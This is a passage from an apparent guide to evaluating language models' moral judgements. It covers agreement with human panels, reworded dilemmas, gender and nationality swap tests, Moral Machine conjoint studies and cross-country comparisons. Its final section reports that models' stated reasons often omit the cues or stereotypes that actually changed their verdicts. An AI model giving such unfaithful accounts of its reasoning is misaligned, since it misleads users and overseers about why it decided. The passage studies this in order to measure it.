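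Matthew Grizzard and colleagues then examined differences that a correlation does not capture, in a *Scientific Reports* study summarised in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse, like the exaggerating model in the table.

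One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57 distinct values. Part of this difference comes from averaging, because a mean over many people can take almost any decimal value, whereas one person filling in the survey would also reuse a few scores. Repeated scores are a problem only when a model gives the same score to situations that people saw as very different, which Grizzard and colleagues say did happen.

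Averaging may also explain some of the exaggeration. If half of a group rates an act −4 and half rates it −2, the average is −3, and a model that agrees with the harsher half is one point away from it. An ordinary panel member could have a large mean absolute error for the same reason. To find out whether a model is unusually extreme, testers should calculate the same error for each person against the average of the others.

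### Why sorting good from bad is enough

Ratings published by Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* can show where such high correlations come from. The researchers took 30 of the 464 scenarios and collected new ratings from people and four models. On the original scenarios, the correlations with people's ratings were 0.97 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.99 for the other three models.

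People's average ratings range from −3.49 to −1.96 for the 14 bad acts and from 2.40 to 3.40 for the 16 good acts. A model that gave every good act a 4 and every bad act a −4 would have a correlation of 0.99 with these averages, the same as GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini's correlation with people is about −0.1 for the good acts alone and about 0.6 for the bad acts alone. These two figures are rough, since each group is small and covers a narrow range, but they suggest that the 0.99 mostly reflects the ability to tell good acts from bad ones. GPT-4o mini's ratings were more extreme than people's on 29 of the 30 scenarios, and its mean absolute error was 0.9 points.

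The full set of 464 may contain more acts in the middle of the scale, so this doesn't show that Dillion and colleagues' result has the same explanation. As a precaution, the company can calculate the correlation separately for acts on each side of the scale, or compare the overall correlation with the score of a model that only sorts good from bad.

### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Schröder and colleagues chose the 30 scenarios for a different purpose. They suspected that models matched people because the scenarios resembled the models' training text, so they changed a few words in each to change its meaning. For example, a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, and ran each model ten times on both versions.

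| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Like the partner tests for the rewording experiments, this test is used alongside another. For the elder's beard, people's average rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became one for "rightfully convicted" prisoners, people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 3.8.

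Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of text, not of meaning. GPT-4o mini's results fit that conclusion well, but Llama's fit it less well because its ratings moved about half as far as people's did. People's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.54. The correlations for Llama (0.80) and CENTAUR (0.83) were not significantly higher after correction for multiple tests. However, separate regression lines for people and for each of these models fitted the ratings significantly better than a shared line.

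Some of the rewordings are also bizarre. In one, a person closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and in another, someone helps a neighbour "paint his dog". People often disagreed more about these versions, so an average near zero may combine opposite opinions. A model may also treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame", which would be helpful in most conversations, although the prompt specified that surprising words were not errors. The researchers wrote the changes to expose this weakness, so the drop in correlation doesn't show how often a model would fail on ordinary new dilemmas. All four models are now dated, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites.

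CENTAUR is the most relevant of the four to fine-tuning. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, and claimed that the result could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. On the reworded scenarios, it did no better than the original Llama model. Fine-tuning on all these human answers therefore did not produce human-like judgements of these cases, though training on moral ratings might have helped more.

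A model that agrees with people on the test dilemmas may not agree with them on close variants. If the company's model answers "unacceptable" to Lena's case, as most of the panel did, the company should also give the changed-fact version to both the model and a new group of people. If only the people's answers change, the model's original agreement with the panel was partly luck.

### Dilemmas that divide people

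In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and colleagues measured distributional agreement on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum, each with an average of 32 comments that judged the narrator. They ran each of ten models at temperature 1, once for every human judgement, and calculated the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers, which is the total variation distance when there are two possible answers.

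GPT models did best, with an average distance of 0.25, followed by Claude models at 0.28. Telling the models to answer as people of particular ages and genders did not reduce the distance, but pooling the answers of several models reduced it slightly, to 0.22. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the distance was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the pooled answers.

Even a model with exactly the same probabilities as the commenters would be at a distance of about 0.1 on an evenly divided dilemma, because 32 answers on each side are a small sample. A model that tossed a coin every time would average about 0.25 over the whole set if the dilemmas are spread evenly between full consensus and an even split, which is nearly the case according to the paper. That is as good as the best single models, although the coin would do well on the divided dilemmas and badly on the clear ones, while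 the models did the opposite. The overall average distance is therefore hard to interpret, and testers should report the distance separately for each level of consensus.

Part of the distance may come from the text, since the commenters read the original posts while the models read versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to remove traces of the forum. The commenters had also chosen to reply and could see other replies, so their answers were not an independent sample.

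Other studies have found the same overconfidence. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the actions that 25 models recommended in 2,262 situations with the choices of ten people per situation. Where people were evenly split, many models recommended the same action nearly every time. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that early versions of GPT-4 mostly shared people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but held them more strongly. Sparing people over animals had an effect of over 0.9 on the models' choices and 0.6 on people's, where 1 would mean that it always decided the case. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) found that models choosing between kidney patients also showed little of people's indecision.

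Whether a model should reproduce human disagreement depends on its use. A researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs the model's answers to vary as people's do. In a model that gives advice, matching this spread reduces agreement with individual people. If the model always answers "unacceptable" on Lena's case, it agrees with a randomly chosen panel member 72% of the time. If it answers "unacceptable" on 72% of runs, as the panel did, agreement falls to about 60%, because the model's answers now vary as well as the panel members'. If the model instead gives everyone the same reply and explains that people disagree, the company can test it by asking it to estimate what share of people would find Lena's act unacceptable and comparing the estimate with 72%.

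### ETHICS and the matching of labels

Majority agreement became the usual measure partly because early benchmarks supplied one label per case. ETHICS, which dates from 2020, is the best-known example. It has five parts, each with a simple question:

- Commonsense morality: is this act clearly wrong?
- Deontology: is this a reasonable excuse for not doing a duty, or a reasonable view of what a role requires?
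- Justice: is this a reasonable expectation or a reasonable way to treat someone?
- Utilitarianism: which of two situations is better?
- Virtue ethics: does this person show a given character trait?

A model scored well if its answers matched the labels. That made models easy to compare, but in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) found that many of the questions tested little moral judgement, because a model could answer them from factual plausibility or individual words. They selected 500 of the better items, 100 from each part, and had three people label each one again.

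Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the new majority labels on 88% to 89% of items, so the test barely distinguishes them. There is also little room for improvement, since the annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate (88%). Agreement varied between parts of the test. Claude matched 91% of the commonsense labels but 82% of the justice labels, and Gemma 12B, a smaller open model, matched about 50% of the utilitarianism labels, which is no better than guessing.

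These scores may also be inflated by contamination, meaning that the models' training text included the test items. ETHICS had been public for years before these models appeared, and Machidon and colleagues kept its original scenarios. Collecting new labels doesn't solve the problem if people mostly give the same answers as before. It is unclear how much contamination contributes, because a model could score well either by memorising the labels or by having good judgement.

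Rewriting the items is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to do thoroughly. After Russo and colleagues had their Reddit posts rewritten, they asked GPT-4o mini three times whether each post seemed to come from the forum. Only 7.2% of the posts went unidentified all three times, and these became the dataset. Some of the identifications were probably guesses, since any story about a family quarrel resembles a post on that forum.

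Machidon and colleagues also compared the reasons for these judgements. Annotators and models that judged an act wrong chose which of ten principles it violated, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping. The overlap between two choices was the number of principles in both, divided by the number in either. For the commonsense items, the average overlap was 0.69 between two of the leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. The models therefore resembled one another much more than they resembled people, but people's reasons overlapped only a little more with each other's than with a model's. This supports the paper's title, but less strongly than if people had agreed more with one another.

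### The panel behind the number

All these measures treat the human answers as correct. If most of the panel are mistaken, a model with good judgement loses points for disagreeing with them. For example, most of the panel might judge Lena harshly because they don't know that her lease required her to report late rent at once. A model that made the same factual mistake would then score higher than one that didn't. The company could check for this by asking panel members for their reasons and reviewing any verdict that depends on a false belief.

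The panel may also judge differently from the company's customers, who will read the advice. Schröder and colleagues recruited people in the United States through an online survey service, and Russo and colleagues used Reddit commenters. Dillion and colleagues expected models to be most accurate for Western English speakers, and doubted that they could represent people whose cultures are missing from the training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Average agreement can also be high when agreement with a particular country or group is poor. If the target values are a written set of principles, agreement with any panel is at best indirect evidence that the model follows them.

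Even with the right panel, the company should test the model on dilemmas like those its customers send in. Suppose the model agrees with the panel's majority on 88 of 100 forum-style dilemmas, but on only 31 of 50 (62%) from customers. The customer figure is the better guide to how the model will perform in use, although with 50 dilemmas it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The company could narrow that margin by collecting more customer dilemmas, but not by adding more from the forum.

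## Group swaps and group comparisons: two meanings of fairness

People use "unfairness" for two different problems, and a model can have either without the other. A model might judge Lena's complaint differently because her flatmate comes from Nigeria rather than Norway. That would be unfair to people in the dilemma, and testers look for it by swapping the groups. A model might also judge quarrels between flatmates as most Norwegians do rather than as most Nigerians do. This need not harm anyone in the dilemma, but Nigerian users could reasonably complain that the model reflects other people's values. Testers look for this second problem by comparing the model's agreement with human answers across countries or languages.

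### The gap and the flip rate

For a group swap, suppose the company writes two versions of each of its 100 dilemmas, which differ only in whether the person under judgement belongs to group A or group B. The mean verdict gap, G, and the swap flip rate, F, are

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i), \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i - b_i|$$

Here a_i is 1 if the model answers "unacceptable" when the person in dilemma i belongs to group A and 0 if it answers "acceptable", and b_i is defined the same way for group B. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but not in the flip rate, as two invented models show.

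| | Harsher on A | Harsher on B | Same verdict | Gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 10 pairs | 10 pairs | 80 pairs | 0 | 20% |
| Slanted model | 10 pairs | 0 pairs | 90 pairs | 10 points | 10% |

Neither group does worse overall under the erratic model, but its verdicts on 20 people depend on their group. The slanted model changes half as many verdicts, and every change goes against group A. The erratic model would look perfectly fair if the company reported only the gap, while reporting only the flip rate would make the slanted model look fairer.

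A gap can also arise by chance. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go against the same group about one time in 500. A split of seven to three or more uneven would happen about one time in three, so it would be weak evidence of a slant.

### What else a swap changes

A swap replaces words, and rewording alone changes some verdicts. Suppose 12% of verdicts flip when the company changes "Norway" to "Nigeria". To interpret that figure, the company needs the repeat disagreement and a rewording-only control, such as changing "Norway" to "Denmark". If the control flips 10% of verdicts, the change of region may account for only about two percentage points. The company should also try several countries in each region, because any one country may have its own associations.

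A first name can suggest a person's race, religion, age and social class as well as their gender. If testers change "Emily" to "Jamal" and the model's judgement changes, they can't tell which of these caused it.

Dialect is even harder to swap, because rewriting Lena's story in a regional or ethnic dialect changes nearly every sentence. The new version may also seem more casual or angrier, and a reader may guess at the narrator's education. An equally casual version in standard grammar is a useful control. Speakers of the dialect should check that the rewrite keeps the original's facts and tone.

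### Changing the gender of emergency patients

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) was an early audit of this kind. It used a language model to help write prompts for 70 kinds of decision about people. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 was more likely to suggest a favourable outcome for women, non-binary people and non-white people in some settings, and less likely to suggest one for older people. Stating in the prompt that discrimination is illegal, or asking the model to think about how to avoid it, significantly reduced these differences.

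In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how models rate the urgency of an emergency patient's need for care, from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. They built 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions from a Boston hospital's records and gave the patients invented first names. Within each pair, they changed the gender and the name, drawing both names from lists for the same race so that the patient's apparent race stayed the same. Five models rated every version at temperature 0. The two middle columns below follow from their published flip rates and ratios.

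| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points |

Nemotron resembles the erratic model, and DeepSeek resembles the slanted one. Group averages showed little sign of either problem. The share of patients placed in the two most urgent levels differed between women and men by at most 2.4 percentage points, and Young and Matthews had set five points in advance as the limit for an acceptable difference.

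Young and Matthews also treated a flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, and they concluded that all five models are sensitive to gender. Their control experiments weaken that conclusion. When they replaced a patient's name with another of the same gender and race, DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its ratings, nearly as many as after the full swap. In another condition, they removed the name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral. If this worked as described, the two prompts in each pair became identical, and any remaining flips were cases where the model rated the same prompt differently. DeepSeek's flip rate was still 11.9%, Mistral's 13.5% and Nemotron's 63.5%. Young and Matthews measured this repeat disagreement directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

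The direction of DeepSeek's flips is better evidence, because random flips should go both ways equally often. They did when only the name changed. After the full swap, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as it rated the man less urgent, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.90 to 2.44. The ratio was 1.57 when only the stated gender and pronouns changed. DeepSeek's ratings therefore seem to depend on gender, though in far fewer cases than its flip rate suggests.

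Gemini's control results are harder to interpret because a change of server may have caused many of the flips. Its flip rate was 18.5% after a change of name alone and 19.2% after a change of gender alone, but only 11.7% when both changed. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender make the model's ratings more stable. But they ran these control conditions through a different company's servers from the main experiment and compared the new ratings with the old ones. A third condition on the new servers also gave a flip rate of about 18%.

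An instruction to ignore demographics, similar to those that helped with Claude 2.0, had mixed results. It brought Gemini's ratio down from 1.34 to 1.10 without changing its flip rate. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Young and Matthews interpret these increases as greater sensitivity to gender. But the instruction may simply have made the two models less stable, which can't be ruled out without a measure of repeat disagreement under the new prompt.

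A model can also do well on a swap test by ignoring the case. When Young and Matthews asked Gemini to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients in the most urgent level. The difference between the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels fell from 2.1 points to 0.2, but the model's agreement with the hospital's ratings (kappa) fell from 0.60 to 0.01. Because the model gave nearly every patient the same rating, the smaller difference is no better evidence of fairness than it would be for a constant model.

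### Swapping gender in moral verdicts

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences from the justice part of ETHICS, such as a claim to deserve a raise for working hard. They wrote each sentence in 27 versions that varied the person's gender, the pronoun, and whether the sentence was about one person or several. Nine models classified all 14,850 sentences as "fair" or "unfair" at temperature 0. They then measured the mean verdict gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of "fair" answers.

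Most models favoured non-binary people over women and women over men. The gap between women and men ranged from 2.4 points in a small DeepSeek model to 14 points in Gemma 2 27B. GPT-4o Mini classified sentences about non-binary people as "fair" 9.8 points more often than sentences about men, and for Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 29.5 points. Grok 4 Fast matched the original labels most often, but its gender gaps are uncertain because two of its published figures are identical to Llama 3.1 8B's.

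The leniency towards non-binary people also lowered agreement with the ETHICS labels. Five of the models were 4 to 9 points more accurate on the versions about women than on those about non-binary people. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the models learned to associate non-binary people with fairness because texts about them often discuss equality and inclusion, but did not test this.

Part of the effect may come from how the sentences mark gender. Every non-binary version states the person's gender outright, while some of the versions about men and women use only "he", "she" or a name. Stating gender outright can change the argument. "I deserve a raise because I work hard" gives one reason, but "I, as a man, deserve a raise because I work hard" also implies a worse one, that the speaker is a man. A model that answers "unfair" to the longer sentence may be responding to that implied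 reason. To rule this out, testers could compare only versions that state gender outright, and add a control that states something irrelevant in the same place, such as "as a resident of this town".

Changes unrelated to gender also had large effects. Llama 3.2 3B classified sentences about "he", "she" or "they" as "fair" 36 points more often than sentences about "you". If a swap changed the pronoun as well as the group, a researcher could easily mistake this effect for bias.

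### When a different verdict is warranted

A swap test assumes that the group has no moral bearing on the case, and this is sometimes false. Serving a guest pork without telling them is worse if they are an observant Muslim than if they are a Lutheran with no dietary rules. A model that gave the same verdict on both versions would pass the swap test even though the cases differ morally.

Young and Matthews excluded the clearest cases. They removed 4,577 obstetric visits from their source data and kept 22 cases out of the swaps because they were linked to one sex, such as patients with prostate complaints. They held age constant within each pair because it affects how urgently a patient needs care.

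Chest pain is harder to classify. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man less urgent in only 10. A difference might be defensible if heart disease were more likely in a man with the same symptoms. But Young and Matthews cite evidence that hospitals have treated women's heart attacks less aggressively than men's, and a model could learn the same neglect from medical records. The swap doesn't show which explanation is correct or which rating was right. Agreement with the hospital's staff can't settle this either, because their ratings may have the same bias.

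Some decisions can also be checked against later outcomes. Young and Matthews compared how often women and men given the same urgency rating were admitted to hospital. The largest difference for DeepSeek was 1.3 percentage points, even though its ratings slanted against women in the swaps. Moral verdicts can't be checked against an outcome like hospital admission, so the company has to decide in advance which differences are warranted.

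Even in the example of Lena's flatmate, changing his nationality might change other facts that matter to the judgement. If Lena lives in a country where Norwegians can settle freely but Nigerians need a student visa, a complaint to the landlord might put a Nigerian student at greater risk. A model that was harsher on Lena in the Nigerian version could be responding to that risk. The company can test this by adding to both versions that a dispute over rent can't affect the student's right to stay. If the difference disappears, the model was probably inferring the risk from his nationality. If it remains, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation.

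Before running the test, the company should therefore sort its pairs into two sets: those where the verdict should stay the same and those where it should change. The pork example belongs in the second set and serves as a partner test.

### Randomising many attributes at once

Swapping one attribute at a time is slow if testers want to study many, such as gender, age and wealth. In a conjoint design, they vary all the attributes at random and estimate the effect of each from the same set of answers. The best-known example in ethics is the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018. It collected about 40 million judgements on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

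In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) put such dilemmas to four models as text. A program generated 50,000 scenarios, but GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of them because of the cost. The scenarios involved nine attributes. Six described who would live or die: people or pets, women or men, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low status, and more or fewer characters. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

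The result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect (AMCE). For gender it is

$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{women}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{men})$$

where each probability is an average over all the other attributes. Because the program assigned gender at random, the women were about as likely as the men to be pedestrians or to be crossing legally. Those attributes therefore can't explain a difference in how often the model spared each gender. If the model spares the women in 60 of 100 choices between women and men, the AMCE is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An AMCE of 0 means that gender made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 means that the model always spared the women.

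Takemoto found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 preferred saving people over pets and women over men, while Llama 2 was almost neutral between people and pets and slightly preferred saving men. PaLM 2 slightly preferred saving the smaller group and, when asked why, often wrongly replied that this would kill fewer people. These results leave out answers that didn't clearly choose a side, which were about 20% of Llama 2's answers and 5% of GPT-4's. If a model declines to choose mainly when the people differ in gender or status, the remaining answers may misrepresent its preferences.

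Takemoto's later study with Ahmad, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covered 52 models, and some of its estimates show how much the models differed.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Over 0.5 | −0.4 |
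| People over pets | 0.6 | Over 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An effect of 0.7 means that Claude 3 Opus spared the women in about 85 of 100 choices between women and men, while people did so in about 55. (One passage of the paper gives people's gender effect as 0.3, but the others give 0.1.) Larger open models tended to be closer to human preferences, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. The Llama models with 70 billion weights were about as close as most versions of GPT-4. All these models are now out of date.

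An AMCE is an average, so it can hide effects that cancel out, as the mean verdict gap can. A model that always spared women among the young and men among the old could have a gender effect of zero. Testers have to estimate the effect separately for each age group to detect this. Young and Matthews found a milder case in their hospital data. Gemini rated women as less urgent 0.91 times as often as it rated men less urgent among patients aged 18 to 44, but 2.13 times as often among those aged 65 or over.

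The design also forces a choice that a fair decision-maker might want to avoid. Someone who thinks gender should never matter can't say so in a single scenario, and can only show it by sparing women and men equally often across many scenarios. A conjoint study therefore measures how much an attribute influences a model when it has to choose. The same model may never mention that attribute when it advises people in its own words.

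### Agreement in different countries

Researchers study fairness to populations by measuring agreement with human answers separately for each population. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) compared 20 models with two international surveys covering 64 countries and 23 moral topics, from divorce to political violence. The World Values Survey supplied answers from 55 countries and the Pew Research Center from 39. The researchers scaled each country's average answer on each topic from −1 (never justifiable or morally unacceptable) to 1 (always justifiable or morally acceptable).

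Each model was asked to recall the social norms on a topic in a given country, reason about whether people there would accept the behaviour, and give a score on the same scale. The score for each question was the average of five answers. On the World Values Survey, the correlation with the human averages ranged from 0.67 for o1-mini to 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus.

The average correlation across the models was 0.82 for Western countries and 0.61 for the rest. Agreement was highest in Western Europe and North America, and lower in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

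These figures measure how well the models predict people's views. A model could predict accurately that most people in a country condemn divorce and still tell a user there that divorce is acceptable. To find out whose values a model's own verdicts reflect, testers would have to ask it the survey questions without naming a country.

Part of the regional gap may also come from the survey data rather than from ignorance of non-Western norms. Mohammadi and colleagues coded refusals and "don't know" as 0, the middle of the scale. Suppose 20% of people in a country refuse to answer a question and everyone else says the behaviour is never justifiable. The recorded average is then −0.8 instead of −1, and a model that predicts −1 loses accuracy even though it is right about everyone who answered. The survey data would contribute to the gap if people outside the West more often refuse sensitive questions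 or hide unpopular opinions from interviewers.

The results for terrorism suggest that this problem is worth checking for. The models gave terrorism an average score of −0.91, yet even the best group of models had a mean absolute error of 0.37. Because the scale stops at −1, most of that error must come from survey averages that were much closer to the middle of the scale than the models' scores. Either people were much more tolerant of terrorism than the models predicted, or the coding of missing answers raised the averages.

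Correlation can also fall because a region's answers vary less across topics. If people in one region condemn nearly every topic, small errors can change the order of the topics and lower the correlation, even if the predictions are as close as they are elsewhere. Comparing the mean absolute error for each region would avoid this problem. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, because averages over large national samples are fairly stable.

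Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the prompts in English. The models therefore didn't have to process questions in Hausa or Bengali, but they may have learned less about places that people mostly describe in other languages. Asking the same questions in English and the local language would help separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of language ability. If a model did better in the local language, the English test would have underestimated its knowledge of the country's norms.

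A model could match a country's average perfectly while matching its city dwellers much better than its villagers, or its majority better than its minorities. The company would need separate results for those groups before it could claim that its model represents the country fairly.

### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, varied the language instead of naming a country. They wrote 460 short dilemmas about a self-driving car, based on the Moral Machine, and used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages. For 19 models, they calculated how often each one spared people over pets, more over fewer, women over men, young over old, fit over unfit, and high status over low. They then measured the distance from human preferences:

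$$\text{MIS} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(h_k - m_k)^2}$$

Here h_k is how often people chose the first option on attribute k, and m_k is how often the model did. The score is 0 for a perfect match and about 2.45 at worst. Human answers were grouped by country, so the researchers matched countries to languages and weighted each language by its number of speakers.

Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6 overall, where lower is better. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because it nearly always made the same choice where people were divided. Most models' answers varied between languages, but their scores had no significant correlation with a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.57 in Maltese. Jin and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of inequality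 between major and minor languages.

This study and *EvalMORAAL* measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Mohammadi and colleagues tested models' knowledge of national opinion on many topics, while Jin and colleagues tested models' own choices in one kind of accident. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text in a language a model was trained on, because some widely spoken languages have relatively little text online.

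A model can even get a good misalignment score without understanding the question. A model that couldn't read a language might choose almost at random and spare each side about half the time. Human preferences in these dilemmas are mostly moderate, so if we convert the human effects from the Moral Machine into shares, random choices would score between 0.5 and 0.6. That is about as good as the best models' scores and better than Llama 3.1 70B's score in Spanish. Poor language ability could therefore hide a difference between languages as easily as create one. Testers should first check that the model can answer factual questions about each translated dilemma, such as how many people are on each side.

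Translation is also a form of rewording, so it needs a rewording-only control. Jin and colleagues tried five phrasings with two Llama models in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five phrasings led to the same choice. Some of the variation between languages may therefore come from sensitivity to wording. The company could estimate how much by comparing the variation between languages with the variation between phrasings in the same language. Translation errors would add further variation, although the researchers asked online workers to assess the quality of 44 of the translations.

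### A panel that favours one group

Matching human answers is a problem if the people favour one group. Suppose the company shows its panel both versions of 100 dilemmas, and in ten pairs the majority condemns the person only in the group B version. The copying model matches all 200 majority verdicts, so its agreement is 100%, but its swap flip rate is 10% and it has a gap of 10 points against group B.

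An impartial model gives the same verdict on both versions of every dilemma. In the ten pairs where the panel treats the groups differently, it can match only one of the two verdicts, so its agreement can't exceed 190 out of 200, or 95%. In general, if the panel's own swap flip rate is d, then

$$\text{highest agreement of an impartial model} = 1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

If the company picks the model with the highest agreement, it will pick the copying model because of that model's bias. Training a model to match the panel's verdicts would teach it the same bias.

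The Moral Machine data contain a real conflict of this kind. People's choices had an effect of 0.5 in favour of the young, 0.3 for high status, 0.2 for the fit and 0.1 for women. Imagine a model that ignored these four attributes but matched people exactly on the other five. Its distance from human preferences in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* would be

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.62$$

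That is close to the best result of any real model (0.6), but the whole distance would come from treating people alike. To reduce it to zero, the model would have to spare an executive over a homeless person in about 65 of 100 cases. Some people would defend the preference for the young because they have more years of life to lose, but a preference for executives is much harder to defend. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the human answers as a description of what people chose, not as a standard for how machines should behave.

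The company can measure its panel's bias before adopting the answers as target values. It should split the panel in half at random and show each half only one version of each dilemma, because people who see both versions may notice the swap and make their answers match. If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the company has to decide whether the group matters in that case. If it doesn't, the company could replace the two targets with the panel's verdict on a version that leaves the group out. Some panel members would still guess at the missing group, so this reduces the bias but may not remove it.

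In the same way, fairness to populations can conflict with fairness to the people in a dilemma. The surveys in *EvalMORAAL* include attitudes to homosexuality, which vary greatly between countries. If the company fine-tuned a model to share each country's average view, the model might judge a gay couple more harshly than a straight couple for the same conduct in one country but not in another. It would then represent both populations accurately but fail the swap test in the first country. The company could instead have the model report local opinion when asked, but base its own verdicts on a rule that ignores sexual orientation. The company would then check the reports against the surveys and the verdicts with swaps.

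## Intervention experiments: whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

People call a model transparent in three senses. The first is that it gives reasons, which anyone can check by reading the answer. The second is plausibility, which means that readers find the reasons convincing, and testers measure it by asking them. The third and strictest is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the verdict.

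Reading a model's stated reasons can't establish whether they are faithful. The rationalising model's defence of its verdict on Lena sounded convincing but had no part in producing that verdict. To find out what produced a verdict, testers have to change the dilemma or the written reasoning and see what happens. Most experiments of this kind use exam questions or other tasks that aren't about ethics.

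### Adding a cue

In the cue test, testers add an irrelevant hint to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. The company could do this in four steps.

1. Run each of the 100 dilemmas and record the verdict.
2. Run each one again with a line of fake metadata that gives the opposite verdict as the "reference answer".
3. Keep only the dilemmas on which the model switches to the verdict in the metadata.
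4. Count how many of those explanations say that the metadata influenced the verdict.

Suppose the cue changes 30 of the 100 verdicts, and nine of those 30 explanations mention it. The acknowledgement rate is

$$A = \frac{\text{changed verdicts whose explanation mentions the cue}}{\text{changed verdicts}} = \frac{9}{30} = 30\%$$

The calculation leaves out the other 70 explanations because the cue didn't change those verdicts, so an explanation's failure to mention it proves little. If the cue had no influence, the omission is accurate. The cue may have made the original verdict less likely without overturning it, but a single run can't show this. Counting all 100 explanations would also penalise a model for resisting cues. A model that changed its verdict on only ten dilemmas and mentioned the cue in nine of those explanations would score 9%, the same as the company's model, although it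 nearly always disclosed the cue's influence.

Many tests use a professor's opinion as the cue, but another person's view can be a legitimate reason to reconsider a moral dilemma. A model is not at fault for changing its verdict in response, though its explanation should mention the opinion. Fake metadata or the order of the options would be a better cue, because neither can justify a moral verdict.

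### Hidden stereotypes

In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young credits the design to Turpin and colleagues, who published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. They added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to the prompts for a set of reasoning problems. These changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the features.

Turpin and colleagues also built a test closer to ethics. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), it has 2,592 questions, each about two people or groups who differ in one attribute, such as race, religion or wealth. Each question asks something the text never states, such as who is incompetent. The researchers added weak evidence that could point to either person, and found that models could use this evidence to justify a choice that actually depended on a stereotype.

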